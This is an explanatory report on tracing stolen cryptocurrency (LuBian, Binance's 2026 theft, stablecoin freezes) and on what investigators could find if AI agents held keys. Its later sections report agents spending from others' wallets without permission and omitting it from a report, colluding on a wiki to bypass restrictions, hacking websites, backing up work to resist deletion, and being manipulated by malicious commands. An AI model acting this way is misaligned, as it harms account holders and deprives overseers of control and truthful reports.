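Chen and LuBian's representatives say that hackers stole the coins from LuBian in December 2020. A spokesperson for Chen asked who had carried out the hack and how the coins had reached the US government. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency said the theft was likely a "state-level hacker operation" led by the United States. The Justice Department responded that it had taken legitimate law enforcement action against Chen.

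Chen's seed phrases alone would not explain the seizure, because the coins moved to new addresses in December 2020 and moving them again required the keys to those addresses. Either the US government was behind the 2020 transfer, or it later obtained the keys or the coins from whoever was. Some people suspect LuBian's software generated weak keys. If a program chooses its keys from too small a range of numbers, a stranger can try them all without breaking into any computer. As with the Mt. Gox thefts, the signatures on the ledger can't show who used the keys. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Bloomberg it was unclear whether the coins had left through a hack, an internal theft or a government operation.

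On March 10, 2026, Chen's lawyers asked Judge Rachel Kovner to dismiss the forfeiture case and make the government explain how it seized the bitcoin. They argued that prosecutors had not linked the coins to a crime. MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi's $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* reports that they also accused the government of misidentifying images. Prosecutors replied that Chen has no standing, or legal right to take part in the case.

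Dozens of others have claimed the coins, which had fallen in value to about $9 billion by late March. They include families of people killed in the attacks of September 11, 2001, who have won US judgments against Iran. The families argue that the coins came from mining in Iran, but prosecutors say the coins' connection to Iran is very weak. Christensen (2026) describes the contest over the coins as a "race to the courthouse". In March a New York judge approved steps to let the families register their judgments in the district that has the bitcoin case, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026).

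Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026. He now faces a further charge there that could lead to the death penalty, according to *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026). An American jury may therefore never hear the criminal case.

### How long each case took

The table lists the main investigations known to have used tracing. For a market or mixer, the delay is measured from its opening unless the table gives another starting event.

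| Case | Starting point | Arrest or seizure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Fog | 2011 | Arrest, April 2021 | About 10 years |
| James Zhong | Theft, September 2012 | Seizure, November 2021 | 9 years 2 months |
| Individual X | Thefts, 2012 to 2013 | Seizure, November 2020 | About 8 years |
| Mt. Gox | Main theft began, October 2011 | Vinnik's arrest, July 2017 | Nearly 6 years |
| Bitfinex | Theft, August 2016 | Main seizure, February 2022 | 5 years 6 months |
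| LuBian | Coins left, December 2020 | US announced custody, October 2025 | At most 4 years 10 months |
| Incognito | October 2020 | Arrest, May 2024 | 3 years 7 months |
| Wall Street Market | Earlier market's exit scam, May 2016 | Arrests, April 2019 | 2 years 11 months |
| Welcome to Video | First payments, June 2015 | Arrest, March 2018 | 2 years 9 months |
| AlphaBay | December 2014 | Arrest, July 2017 | 2 years 7 months |
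| Silk Road | 2011 | Arrest, October 2013 | Over 2 years |
| Shaun Bridges | Theft, January 2013 | Charges, March 2015 | 2 years 2 months |
| Hansa | Operators moved their servers, 2016 | Police takeover, June 2017 | At least 6 months |

Most of the markets were shut down within four years, perhaps because their operators had to keep running a public business while police looked for them. A thief can leave the coins untouched, so the delays after thefts were generally longer.

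### The thefts nobody has solved

In the opinion piece *Blockchain*, financial crime consultant Marrinan (2025) argues that "all a good investigator needs is time" and cites the Bitfinex and Prince Group cases. But, as with the darknet market arrests, solved cases can't show how often time is enough. Marrinan also gives the blockchain too much credit for exposing Prince Group's 76,000 fake social media accounts, since prosecutors described them using documents Chen had kept.

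Nobody can calculate the share of large thefts that remain unsolved, because no complete list of such thefts exists. The LuBian theft, if it was one, may be the largest ever, and it went unreported for years. Criminals rarely report their losses to the police, so other thefts like those from Silk Road may still be unknown.

Thefts that researchers studied before their outcomes were known are a fairer sample than the famous successes. Reid and Harrigan studied the theft from allinvain, and Meiklejohn and colleagues gave figures for four more. Some of the Bitcoinica and Bitfloor coins later helped connect Vinnik to the laundering, but there seems to be no public record of a conviction for any of these five thefts. Five is a small sample, and investigators may have identified some of the thieves without charging them.

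Authorities can sometimes recover stolen money without identifying the thief. The U.S. Department of Justice used civil forfeiture, which doesn't require a criminal defendant, to return more than $680,000 to the bankruptcy trustee of SafeMoon, a cryptocurrency company. It did so without identifying either the original thief or the operator of a bot involved in the case.

Even the best-known cases look less successful when measured by the amount recovered. Thieves took about 870,000 bitcoin in the main Mt. Gox theft, the Bitfinex hack and the two Silk Road thefts combined. The US government has recovered roughly 230,000, or 26 percent, and almost none of that came from Mt. Gox.

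Individual X still had nearly 99 percent of the stolen bitcoin when the government took it, Zhong had about 94 percent of his proceeds at the time of the search, and 79 percent of the Bitfinex coins were still in the hacker's wallet. The Mt. Gox thieves probably sold most of their bitcoin within a few years. Investigators could still trace those coins and charge people with laundering them, but most of the coins had passed to other owners by then.

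## Can funds be followed and stopped when the thief is out of reach?

On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. US authorities blame North Korea, where American agents can't search a house as they could James Zhong's in Georgia. Token issuers working with investigators still blocked nearly half of the money within days, without needing to know who held the keys.

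### The first hour

According to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), money began leaving Binance's hot wallets at about 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time. These wallets stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. On Ethereum, the hackers submitted authorisations with valid signatures that let a Binance wallet run their code, then used that code to empty the wallet. Other wallets seemed to send ordinary signed transfers. The evidence in TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* points to a break-in at the systems Binance used to sign its payments.

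Some of the stolen funds were in currencies such as ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer, but billions more were in stablecoins. The contracts for USDT and USDC each contain a blacklist that only the issuer can change. Once the issuer adds an address, the contract rejects any payment from it, even one with a valid signature. To act, the issuer needs the address and a good reason. Binance could supply the reason because it knew it had not approved the withdrawals.

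The hackers therefore hurried to exchange their stablecoins for ether, which nobody could block. They moved $500 million of the stablecoins into one wallet and, over nearly 20 minutes, swapped $325 million for ether worth $285 million. They lost $40 million, or 12 percent, probably because such large purchases push up the price. Ten minutes later they sent the other $175 million to intermediate wallets.

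The freezes began at 5:14 p.m., 54 minutes after the first transfers. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on TRM Labs' timings, reports that Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. At the speed of the earlier swaps, the hackers would have needed nearly two more hours to exchange that much, probably at worsening prices.

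The swap passed the $325 million in stablecoins to whoever supplied the ether, so freezing those tokens afterwards would mostly have hurt people other than the thief.

### How much the freezes stopped

The first two freezes totaled about $1.8 billion, and higher figures soon followed. The next day, White's *It's always North Korea* (2026) put the total at about $2.4 billion. Binance put it at roughly $3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Sinkewicz's *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (2026) reported more than $2.7 billion on November 12, and the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reported over $2.9 billion on November 23.

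Some of these figures cover only the tokens that issuers froze, while the Justice Department also counted money that was seized or returned. The best estimate is about 45 percent of the theft.

TRM Labs wrote that the hackers still held roughly $2.4 billion, but Novaknown's breakdown shows that this was only their ether and bitcoin. Elliptic also counted other currencies and found about $3.25 billion across more than 800 addresses, as quoted in *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea's TraderTraitor* (Muncaster, 2026).

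A freeze also leaves the tokens at the thief's address, where neither the thief nor the victim can use them. To return some of the money to Binance, the Justice Department has started a forfeiture action over more than $1.1 billion. This appears to be a civil case, like the one over SafeMoon's stolen money, so it would not need a defendant. Without waiting for the result, Binance replaced the missing coins from its reserves and reopened for deposits and withdrawals on November 1.

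### How analysts tied the theft to North Korea

Within hours, Chainalysis, TRM Labs and ZachXBT, a pseudonymous independent investigator, blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Chainalysis based its assessment on what the hackers did on the blockchains after the theft. TRM Labs also used sources outside the blockchains and said it had "high confidence" in the result (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). The firm found that the theft shared several features with earlier North Korean ones, including the 2025 theft from Bybit.

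Analysts also knew of an address involved in both the Binance theft and a recent theft from another exchange, Bitget. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) notes that Bitget had accused North Korean hackers of taking more than $387 million.

How much a shared address proves depends on when it was used. If the hackers used it to pay for preparing both thefts, the same people were very likely behind both. If the stolen money only arrived there later, the address could belong to a launderer or a service with many clients. In either case the address links the two thefts, but identifying anyone takes other evidence. If Bitget misidentified its hackers, relying on the shared address would repeat that mistake in the Binance case.

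The FBI named TraderTraitor on October 31, two days after the theft, and the Secret Service did the same that weekend. Their agreement adds some weight, since they may have had intelligence that the companies lacked. But the FBI's statement was brief, and the bureau also uses the analytics firms' software, so these judgements were not fully independent. Binance's own computers may also have yielded little evidence. The company first blamed an engineer's laptop, then found "additional points of breach", and said the attackers had used a mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces.

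White had called North Korea's involvement "very likely" before the analysts gave their views, because North Korea is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size. Chainalysis attributes almost 90 percent of the losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. It published that figure after the Binance theft and presumably counted the theft in it, so the figure isn't separate evidence of who stole from Binance.

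North Korea denies involvement. The attribution is probably right, given the country's record and the number of agencies and companies that agree, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

### Who holds the keys now?

TraderTraitor is a group that security companies also call Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces. Naming the group doesn't identify the person who can move the money, and that person may not belong to it.

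Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor immediately passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. If Barnhart is right, people who believe they are watching North Korea move its money are "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work".

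Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, attributed the same activity to TraderTraitor itself. Vaughn said the group had prepared its procedures in advance, so that each stage begins as soon as a wallet has funds or a market has enough money to trade against. The ledger can't settle this disagreement, because hackers can hand over a wallet by giving somebody its private key, which the ledger doesn't record.

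The answer matters for attribution, because a laundering pattern that resembles Bybit's might identify the same launderers rather than the same hackers. It also affects whom the police could arrest, though it made no difference to the freezes.

### Laundering on autopilot

By November 2, Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and about 40,000 transactions, with the funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, going through 12,000 wallets takes about three and a half days, which is roughly how long the hackers had had the money, so they seem to have kept up the pace day and night.

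Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson said the laundering was "on autopilot". He thought it was probably automated with people overseeing it, and that an AI agent wasn't running it. The regular timing is good evidence of a program, but much weaker evidence of whether that program was an AI agent or an ordinary script. Nobody has a tested way to tell the two apart on the ledger, so Robinson's view on that point rests on experience.

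The speed causes more trouble for the companies that screen payments than for the analysts who trace them. Elliptic's software could still count every transfer, but an exchange has to decide whether to accept a deposit when it arrives. A wallet that passes a check in the morning may receive stolen funds in the afternoon. The FBI published a list of the hackers' addresses on October 31, but at one new wallet every 25 seconds, about 3,500 more would have appeared within a day. The bureau therefore also asked companies to block transactions "derived from" the listed addresses, which requires continuous tracing.

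Some services refused or said they could not comply. The FBI's appeal extended to the operators of the computers that run THORChain, the swap service that the Bybit hackers had also used. According to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters report, THORChain says on its website that it does not censor transactions or check customers' identities. Its co-founder Chad Barraford argued that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. That may be true of small sums, but other services without identity checks might not handle hundreds of millions of dollars as easily. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called the FBI's decision to single out one service "pretty extraordinary".

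By November 27, Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through THORChain. Elliptic cautioned that some of it may have gone through more than once, which would make the true amount smaller. TRM Labs estimated THORChain's fees from these transactions at up to $1 million.

The launderers also began using CoinJoins on a large scale in mid-November. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports Elliptic's finding that about 90 percent of this mixing had happened in the previous four days. By November 27 the total had reached $342 million, most of it through a service that one pseudonymous person coordinates. CoinJoins make the coins harder to trace, but Elliptic expects the launderers to need another service, such as a broker, to turn them into cash.

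### How the Bybit theft compares

The theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit on February 21, 2025 is the closest comparison, because the FBI blamed the same group. In *The Bybit Hack*, TRM Labs describes overlaps between the wallets in that theft and wallets from earlier North Korean thefts. The FBI named North Korea five days after the Bybit theft.

| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
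|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | About $1.5 billion | About $6.4 billion |
| What the hackers took | Ether and related tokens | Stablecoins, ether, bitcoin and other currencies |
| Early movement | At least $160 million laundered in 48 hours | $325 million swapped in about 20 minutes |
| Time until the FBI named the group | 5 days | 2 days |
| Share frozen | About 4 percent after two months | About 45 percent after four weeks |

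The early figures suggest that the Binance hackers were far quicker than Bybit's, but they had more reason to hurry because they held stablecoins, which an issuer could freeze. Bybit's hackers had few such assets. The figures also measure different things. Exchanging stablecoins for ether protected the Binance money from a freeze but did little to hide it, whereas TRM Labs' figure for Bybit covers money that had gone through "illicit channels".

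The later stages may have gone more slowly this time. After the Bybit theft, five Binance deposit addresses received more than $900 million from THORChain in ten days. In Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won*, the head of the tracing firm ChainArgos said that only the stolen ether could plausibly explain such volumes. The Binance launderers took four weeks to put $600 million through THORChain. They may have found the funds harder to sell, or been in less of a hurry once the stablecoins were gone.

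In April 2025, two months after the theft from Bybit, its chief executive Ben Zhou said that about 69 percent of the money was still traceable, 28 percent had "gone dark" and just under 4 percent was frozen. Most of the money could therefore be followed, but very little had been stopped. These are Bybit's own figures, and they don't show how much was still traceable a year after the theft. Nick Carlsen, a North Korea specialist at TRM Labs, thought that the hackers were trying to overwhelm investigators with rapid transactions, and the money probably became harder to trace as they continued.

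Much of the improvement in freezing money over the 20 months came from which cryptocurrencies Binance had kept in its hot wallets, so investigators don't seem to have become ten times better at it. If the hackers had taken only ether and bitcoin, Tether and Circle would have had nothing to freeze.

### Which assets could be stopped without a name

| Stolen asset | Could an issuer freeze it? | What happened |
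|---|---|---|
| USDT and USDC | Yes | The issuers froze about $1.8 billion in the first wave, but $325 million in stablecoins had already become ether |
| TRX, the currency of the Tron blockchain | No | The launderers moved almost all of it across bridges by early November, and it arrived on Ethereum as ether |
| Ether | No | The hackers held about 584,000 in early November and moved out 488,000 later that month |
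| Bitcoin | No | The hackers held 18,327 in early November, and the launderers later used CoinJoins |
| XRP, SOL and NEAR, the currencies of three other blockchains | No | About $439 million had not moved by early November |

The last row is the clearest case of funds that investigators could trace but not control. Tracing these coins did not require following them through any swaps, but investigators did not have the private keys. In the Bitfinex case, they eventually had the keys.

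A thief holding assets without an issuer is sometimes less safe than the table suggests. In 2022 a hacker created 2 million units of BNB, the currency of a blockchain closely tied to Binance, worth about $570 million. The platform intervened, and the hacker got away with only about $115 million. It could do so because a small group of operators ran the blockchain and could agree to halt it. Bitcoin and Ethereum have far too many independent participants for this to be a realistic remedy.

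Ether and bitcoin also become easier to stop when they reach an exchange, which can freeze the deposit. If a launderer swaps bitcoin for USDT to pay a broker, Tether can once again freeze the money. Tracing therefore remains useful after the first hour, as long as someone recognises the money when it arrives. CoinJoins are a serious obstacle because an exchange has no reason to hold a deposit it can't connect to the theft.

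Some of the hackers' loss came from a fall in the price of bitcoin. The dollar values in Elliptic's reports imply a price of about $77,500 in early November and $64,500 when the mixing increased later that month, so coins the hackers hadn't sold lost about a sixth of their value.

Redbord expects the laundering to take months or even years. The original haul equaled about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, so the country would gain a great deal even if the launderers kept a large cut and investigators stopped most of the rest.

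## What could investigators identify if no person held the keys?

In the cases so far, investigators were looking for people, even when software moved the money. An AI agent could hold its own private key and sign payments that nobody reviews. What police could find would depend on who runs the agent and whose computers it runs on, and the ledger doesn't record either.

The agent may run on a known customer's account or inside a known laboratory, or someone who hides their identity may have set it up. It may also have no operator because the person who started it has died, lost interest or lost control of it. No one seems to have documented an agent that has no operator and pays its own costs, so what follows about such agents is inference.

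### One flow of money, three possible keyholders

Suppose an AI agent creates an address, A, and receives 200 USDC there. It advertises a fake investment fund, and victims send 50,000 USDC to the same address. The agent swaps 40,000 USDC for ether, which goes to a new address, B. It pays 2,000 USDC to a company that rents out servers and 1,000 to a company that sells access to AI models. It sends another 5,000 to address C, which has no label. That leaves 2,200 USDC at A.

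An investigator could follow these payments in an afternoon. The ledger entries would be the same whoever ran the agent, but the records of the companies that sent or received the money would differ.

| Where the trace leads | Known customer | Hidden operator | No operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the first 200 USDC | An exchange account in the customer's name | A mixer or a money mule's account | A former operator, or the agent's earlier income |
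| Server company | The customer's billing details and the agent's files | A false name, but genuine login records and files | An account the agent opened, and its files |
| Model provider | The customer's instructions | Instructions from somebody unnamed | Logs with no recent instructions from a person |
| Address C | Perhaps the customer's own account | Perhaps the operator's route to cash | Another supplier, or the agent itself |
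| Ether at address B | A court can order the customer to give up any key they hold | Police need the operator or the server | Police need the server |

If the agent belongs to a known customer, the investigation resembles many earlier ones. Investigators trace the 200 USDC to an exchange, which supplies a name. Establishing what the customer wanted may be harder. Somebody who told the agent to set up a fake fund has taken part in a fraud, but somebody who only told it to increase their savings may not have known what it was doing. Investigators could find the customer's instructions in the model provider's logs, if the provider has kept them.

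A hidden operator would avoid paying from an exchange account in their own name. But they had to connect to a server at least once to install the agent, and they presumably want some of the money eventually. Either step could expose them. Wall Street Market's administrators had to keep logging in to run the site, and a failing VPN connection exposed one of them. Someone who starts an agent and leaves it alone for a year connects far less often, so investigators have fewer mistakes to exploit.

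If nobody runs the agent any more, the first funder may be someone who once gave it 200 USDC for a legitimate purpose. Address C may belong to another supplier, in which case no person has profited. Investigators could still identify the company whose computers the agent was using, and that company could switch them off.

Newly mined coins have no earlier owner, so tracing them backwards ends with the miner or the mining pool that paid them out. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency without being told to, using the graphics processors meant for its training. The hardware did have an owner, however, and the researchers developing ROME appear to have worked for the Chinese company Alibaba.

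Some of the money in the invented case could be recovered even without a name. Circle could freeze the 2,200 USDC at A, and the 5,000 at C if nobody had moved it. Police could not move the ether at B until they had the key, which is probably on the server.

### Is there always a person to hold responsible?

An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't form criminal intent, so TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* advises investigators to look for the people who gave it the power to act. The paper concludes that autonomy "does not sever the link between transaction and human accountability". It says investigators should ask who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent, who profited, and whether the deployment was negligent, reckless or intentional. The ledger helps show who controlled the wallet and who profited, but to find out who configured the agent, investigators need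 server logs, cloud records and evidence of its connections to other services.

This is mainly a claim about the law. A prosecutor can use it to decide whom to look for, but may still not find them. The questions work well for a known customer. If the agent has no operator, perhaps nobody else controlled the wallet or kept the money, and the person who configured the agent may have done nothing wrong. A prosecutor might argue that a laboratory that lost control of an agent had failed to take proper precautions. TRM Labs lists such a failure among the things investigators may need to prove. The prosecutor could then have a company to hold liable, but wouldn't recover the ether that way.

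Gopinath (2026), writing on TRM Labs' technical blog, is less confident about the evidence. *Why Crypto Crime Defense Has a Context Problem, Not a Data Problem* warns that clustering fails when agents use a new wallet for each step and fund it through services that hide the source: "Each wallet is new. There is nothing to cluster." Lists of known criminal addresses don't help either, because a new address won't be on them yet.

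But Gopinath also points out that every step stays on the public ledger. In the invented case, no clustering rule would connect B to A, yet anybody could follow the swap from one to the other. The investigator couldn't tell whether B belonged to the agent or to someone the agent had paid. The trail breaks only if a mixer or a similar service stands between the wallets. None of this requires AI, because an ordinary script can create thousands of wallets.

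In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) fear a worse outcome. In their example, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a contract on a blockchain. The contract could be very difficult to remove. If the agent operates under a pseudonym or runs on a decentralised network, there may be no way to identify it or turn it off. The victims might then have nobody to prosecute and no funds to recover. Outsiders might not even realise that an AI was responsible, so nobody could judge how common such crimes were.

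This example still involves a person, the one who gave the instruction. Police would have to find that person and prove what they intended, which is difficult but familiar. The contract is a purer case of money without a human keyholder, because a contract account has no private key. The contract could keep taking victims' money after police switched off the agent. Marino and Juels also imagine a contract that automatically pays a reward for a crime. Whoever claimed the reward would probably be a person, though, and investigators could trace the payment to them.

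Marino and Juels acknowledge several weaknesses in their position. Criminals can lose their anonymity when they change cryptocurrency into ordinary money, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and some contracts include a way to stop them, so there would often be something to confiscate. A missing culprit needn't prevent confiscation, as the civil forfeiture in the SafeMoon case showed, but the lack of a key is usually a bigger obstacle.

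### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Some companies advertise wallets as a way for AI agents to earn, spend and "survive" by themselves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research group IC3, argues that this confuses several things. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. It has "execution autonomy" if outsiders can't tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet lets an agent make payments without a person's approval, but it provides neither kind of autonomy, and the operator can still shut down the servers the agent runs on.

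This seems right for agents that run on ordinary servers, as most probably do. But police must find a server before they can shut it down, so the argument is more reassuring when the agent belongs to a known customer than when its operator is hidden. The survey's summary also lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with decentralisation and cryptocurrency.

Ari Juels co-wrote both papers, and they are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Allen and colleagues describe what a wallet does by itself. Marino and Juels worry most about agents that also run on decentralised networks. They cite a partnership that lets developers run agents inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor designed to keep data secret even from the computer's owner.

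If an agent created its key inside such an area, perhaps no person would ever see it. The computer's owner could still turn it off, but another machine in the network might take over. If no other machine had the key, turning off the computer would stop the agent but might also make the money permanently inaccessible. Victims would then be unable to recover it, just as if a human thief had died with the only copy of the key.

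### The payment OpenAI found in its logs

In 2026 an AI agent spent from someone else's wallet. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) recounts the case from OpenAI's own report. On June 26, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and make it work on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum software. The task required a small amount of Sepolia's test currency to pay fees, but OpenAI had given the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend from one.

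The model tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then checked 362 addresses whose seed phrases were already public and found one with enough tokens. Internal logs show that it considered whether it had permission and reasoned that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It finished the task but left the spending out of its final report.

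OpenAI found the payment on September 25, three months later, while auditing earlier runs. Its report described the main risk as a model that can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission". Fortune's headline calls this a robbery, which is a strong word for tokens worth almost nothing, but the same reasoning would have been much more serious with real money.

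The ledger would have been little help in identifying the spender. Anyone who knew the public phrase could have produced the same valid signature, and an investigator who relied on the address might have suspected whoever had created the wallet. OpenAI's logs showed the model, the task and the reason for the payment. They also recorded the model's reasoning at the time, which investigators rarely have in cases against people.

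But the logs had been available since June, and only OpenAI could read them. No victim had an obvious reason to complain about a few worthless tokens, so without the audit the incident might have stayed unknown. Future logs may also be less informative. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI found in its own tests that its Astra model's written reasoning was substantially less useful for detecting possible misbehaviour.

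### How outsiders identified OpenAI's agents

Outside researchers have also linked AI agents to OpenAI without access to its logs. On September 4, 2026, four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, a German-language site that people had almost stopped using. The agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, yet they used the wiki to exchange answers to timed research questions and share ways around their restrictions.

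The agents first managed to write to the wiki on May 24, and their activity rose sharply on June 16. Several clues pointed to OpenAI.

| Clue | Why it pointed to OpenAI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI | The agents seemed to be naming their developer | Anyone can choose such a name |
| About 98.5 percent of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure IP addresses | The agents appeared to run in a large data centre | Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has many customers |
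| OpenAI's ChatGPT-User service produced related traffic | The service fetches web pages for OpenAI's products | A member of the public can also prompt ChatGPT to visit a page |
| OpenAI-related IP addresses first visited on June 21, and the edits almost ceased the next day | Staff had apparently found the agents and stopped them | The timing could be a coincidence |

Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) gives the figure for Azure, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* mentions the ChatGPT-User traffic. No single clue was enough, but together they made a strong case, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. The account names were a mistake similar to those that exposed darknet market operators, but the agents repeated it thousands of times.

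Police could have gone further with the Azure IP addresses alone. Microsoft presumably knows which customer was using each address at a given time, so a subpoena to a cloud company could identify the customer behind an AI agent, much as a subpoena to Coinbase identified Richard Gratkowski. The wiki kept a public record of its visitors' IP addresses. A blockchain doesn't record IP addresses, so an investigator who had only the agents' payments would first need to find a company the agents had paid or a website they had used.

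The researchers had identified a company but not the staff responsible for the agents. They could not tell whether the agents were in training or being tested, and they did not have the agents' internal reasoning, which might have explained their behaviour. Outsiders depended on OpenAI for those answers, and it had said nothing publicly. Nolan reports that no US law required the company to disclose the incident. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

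OpenAI has also limited outside access to its records. After its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the company invited three outside researchers to investigate. It set the terms, restricted the review to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. Police with a warrant could demand much more, but they would need to know there was something to look for.

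### The failed attempts on a cryptocurrency exchange

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, found more agent activity in the public records of a web security service. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from AI agents. Some of the agents tried to break into three public data providers, including an Australian government website, after failing to get information by normal means. The researchers saw no sign that these attempts succeeded, but their records were incomplete.

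*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agents' most recent activity, in September 2026, which seemed to include failed attempts to hack a cryptocurrency exchange and to trade cryptocurrency. A failed break-in moves no money, so it would normally leave no record on a blockchain. Investigators who watched only the ledger would not learn of such an agent until it succeeded.

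Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attacks on data providers to the agents on the German wiki by their shared targets, tactics and timing. Activity at the web security service and on the wiki also collapsed on the same day. Linking agents this way is similar to grouping wallets by their habits and has the same weakness, since separate groups of agents may behave alike if they run the same model on the same kind of task. The evidence about who made the September attempts is weaker, and OpenAI's agents may not have been responsible.

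News coverage has already merged two groups of agents that may be separate. Fortune reported that Transluce had tied the attacks to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Transluce's report ties the attacks to the agents on the wiki, a different group according to collusion.wiki. The mistake would resemble an investigator wrongly merging two clusters, although here both groups belonged to the same company.

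Every agent firmly identified in these incidents ran for a known laboratory, on computers with a known owner, so these cases are little help in estimating how often police could identify a hidden operator. Agents with careful operators are less likely to appear in such reports, just as darknet market operators who escaped are missing from the court records.

### What an AI can do without, and what it needs

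Many successful investigations depended on the suspects' ordinary human needs. Ilya Lichtenstein had gold sent to his home, and AlphaBay's Alexandre Cazes had exchange accounts in his own name and his wife's. An AI agent doesn't need a house, a car or a bank account. If it can pay for everything in cryptocurrency, it may never open an exchange account, and then there would be none of the customer records that identified so many people.

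An AI agent has no reason to fear prison. Individual X signed away 69,370 bitcoin, and James Zhong surrendered 1,004 that agents had not found, both presumably hoping for better treatment. Prosecutors have no comparable offer or threat to make to an AI agent, although they could pressure its operator if it has one.

A human thief can leave stolen coins alone for years, as the Bitfinex hacker mostly did, but an AI agent that wants to keep running has to keep paying for computing. If the 3,000 USDC for servers and model access in the invented case is a monthly bill, the 2,200 USDC left at A won't cover the next one. The agent would then have to start selling its ether, which would last about 13 months if its price stayed the same. Every payment adds an entry to the ledger and leads to a supplier that may have records.

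Suppliers may not know that their customer is an AI. A server company that never asks for identification can't give the police a name, but it has login records and can turn off the machine. Companies in some countries will ignore foreign requests, as some exchanges do. An agent can avoid the model provider and its logs by running a freely downloadable model on a rented server, but it then needs a more powerful and expensive server.

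The key is also easier to find in one respect, because an agent that signs its own payments must keep it where its software can use it at any time, while a person can write a seed phrase on paper and hide it. Police who copy the right server while it is running may well get the key too, unless a trusted execution environment protects it. Agents in OpenAI's tests have noticed when somebody was removing their work. On the wiki, one saw a moderator deleting pages and made a backup. An agent with money might move its funds if it saw signs of an investigation, so police would have reason to copy the server secretly, much as they secretly took over Hansa.

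AI agents also have weaknesses that people mostly don't. Marino and Juels mention Lobstar Wilde, an agent that meant to tip somebody $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker used malicious commands to make another agent, AIxbt, send away about $100,000 in ether. Investigators could conceivably use similar commands to recover stolen money, if the law allowed it, but no police force is publicly known to have tried. Newer models may be much harder to fool.

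### AI agents on the investigators' side

Investigators can use AI agents as well. When a suspicious payment triggers an alert today, an analyst may have to consult about seven sources, including blockchain software, sanctions lists, old cases and court records, and then write a report. Gopinath proposes an agent that queries the available sources simultaneously, traces the money across blockchains and drafts an assessment with a citation for every claim. It could also prepare a request to freeze stablecoins, which a person would have to approve before the issuer reviewed it.

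Gopinath expects this to cut evidence gathering from days to minutes. The article describes a design and gives no test results, and TRM Labs sells investigation software. Stablecoin issuers have shown that humans can also act quickly when a victim reports a theft immediately. The proposed agent would probably help most with the many smaller cases that nobody has time to examine, such as those of the fraud victims whom the police told not to expect their money back.

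Speed also brings a risk of error. An analyst in a hurry may approve a confidently worded draft without checking it, and a wrong label could then lead to a freeze within minutes. Gopinath wants the software to flag uncertain findings and send them to a person for closer review.

The agent would not have access to exchanges' customer records, bank data or police intelligence, because the law restricts who can see them. In the invented case, the agent could find addresses B and C and the payments to the two suppliers almost immediately. To learn who had rented the server, an investigator would still have to send the company a legal request and wait for the answer.
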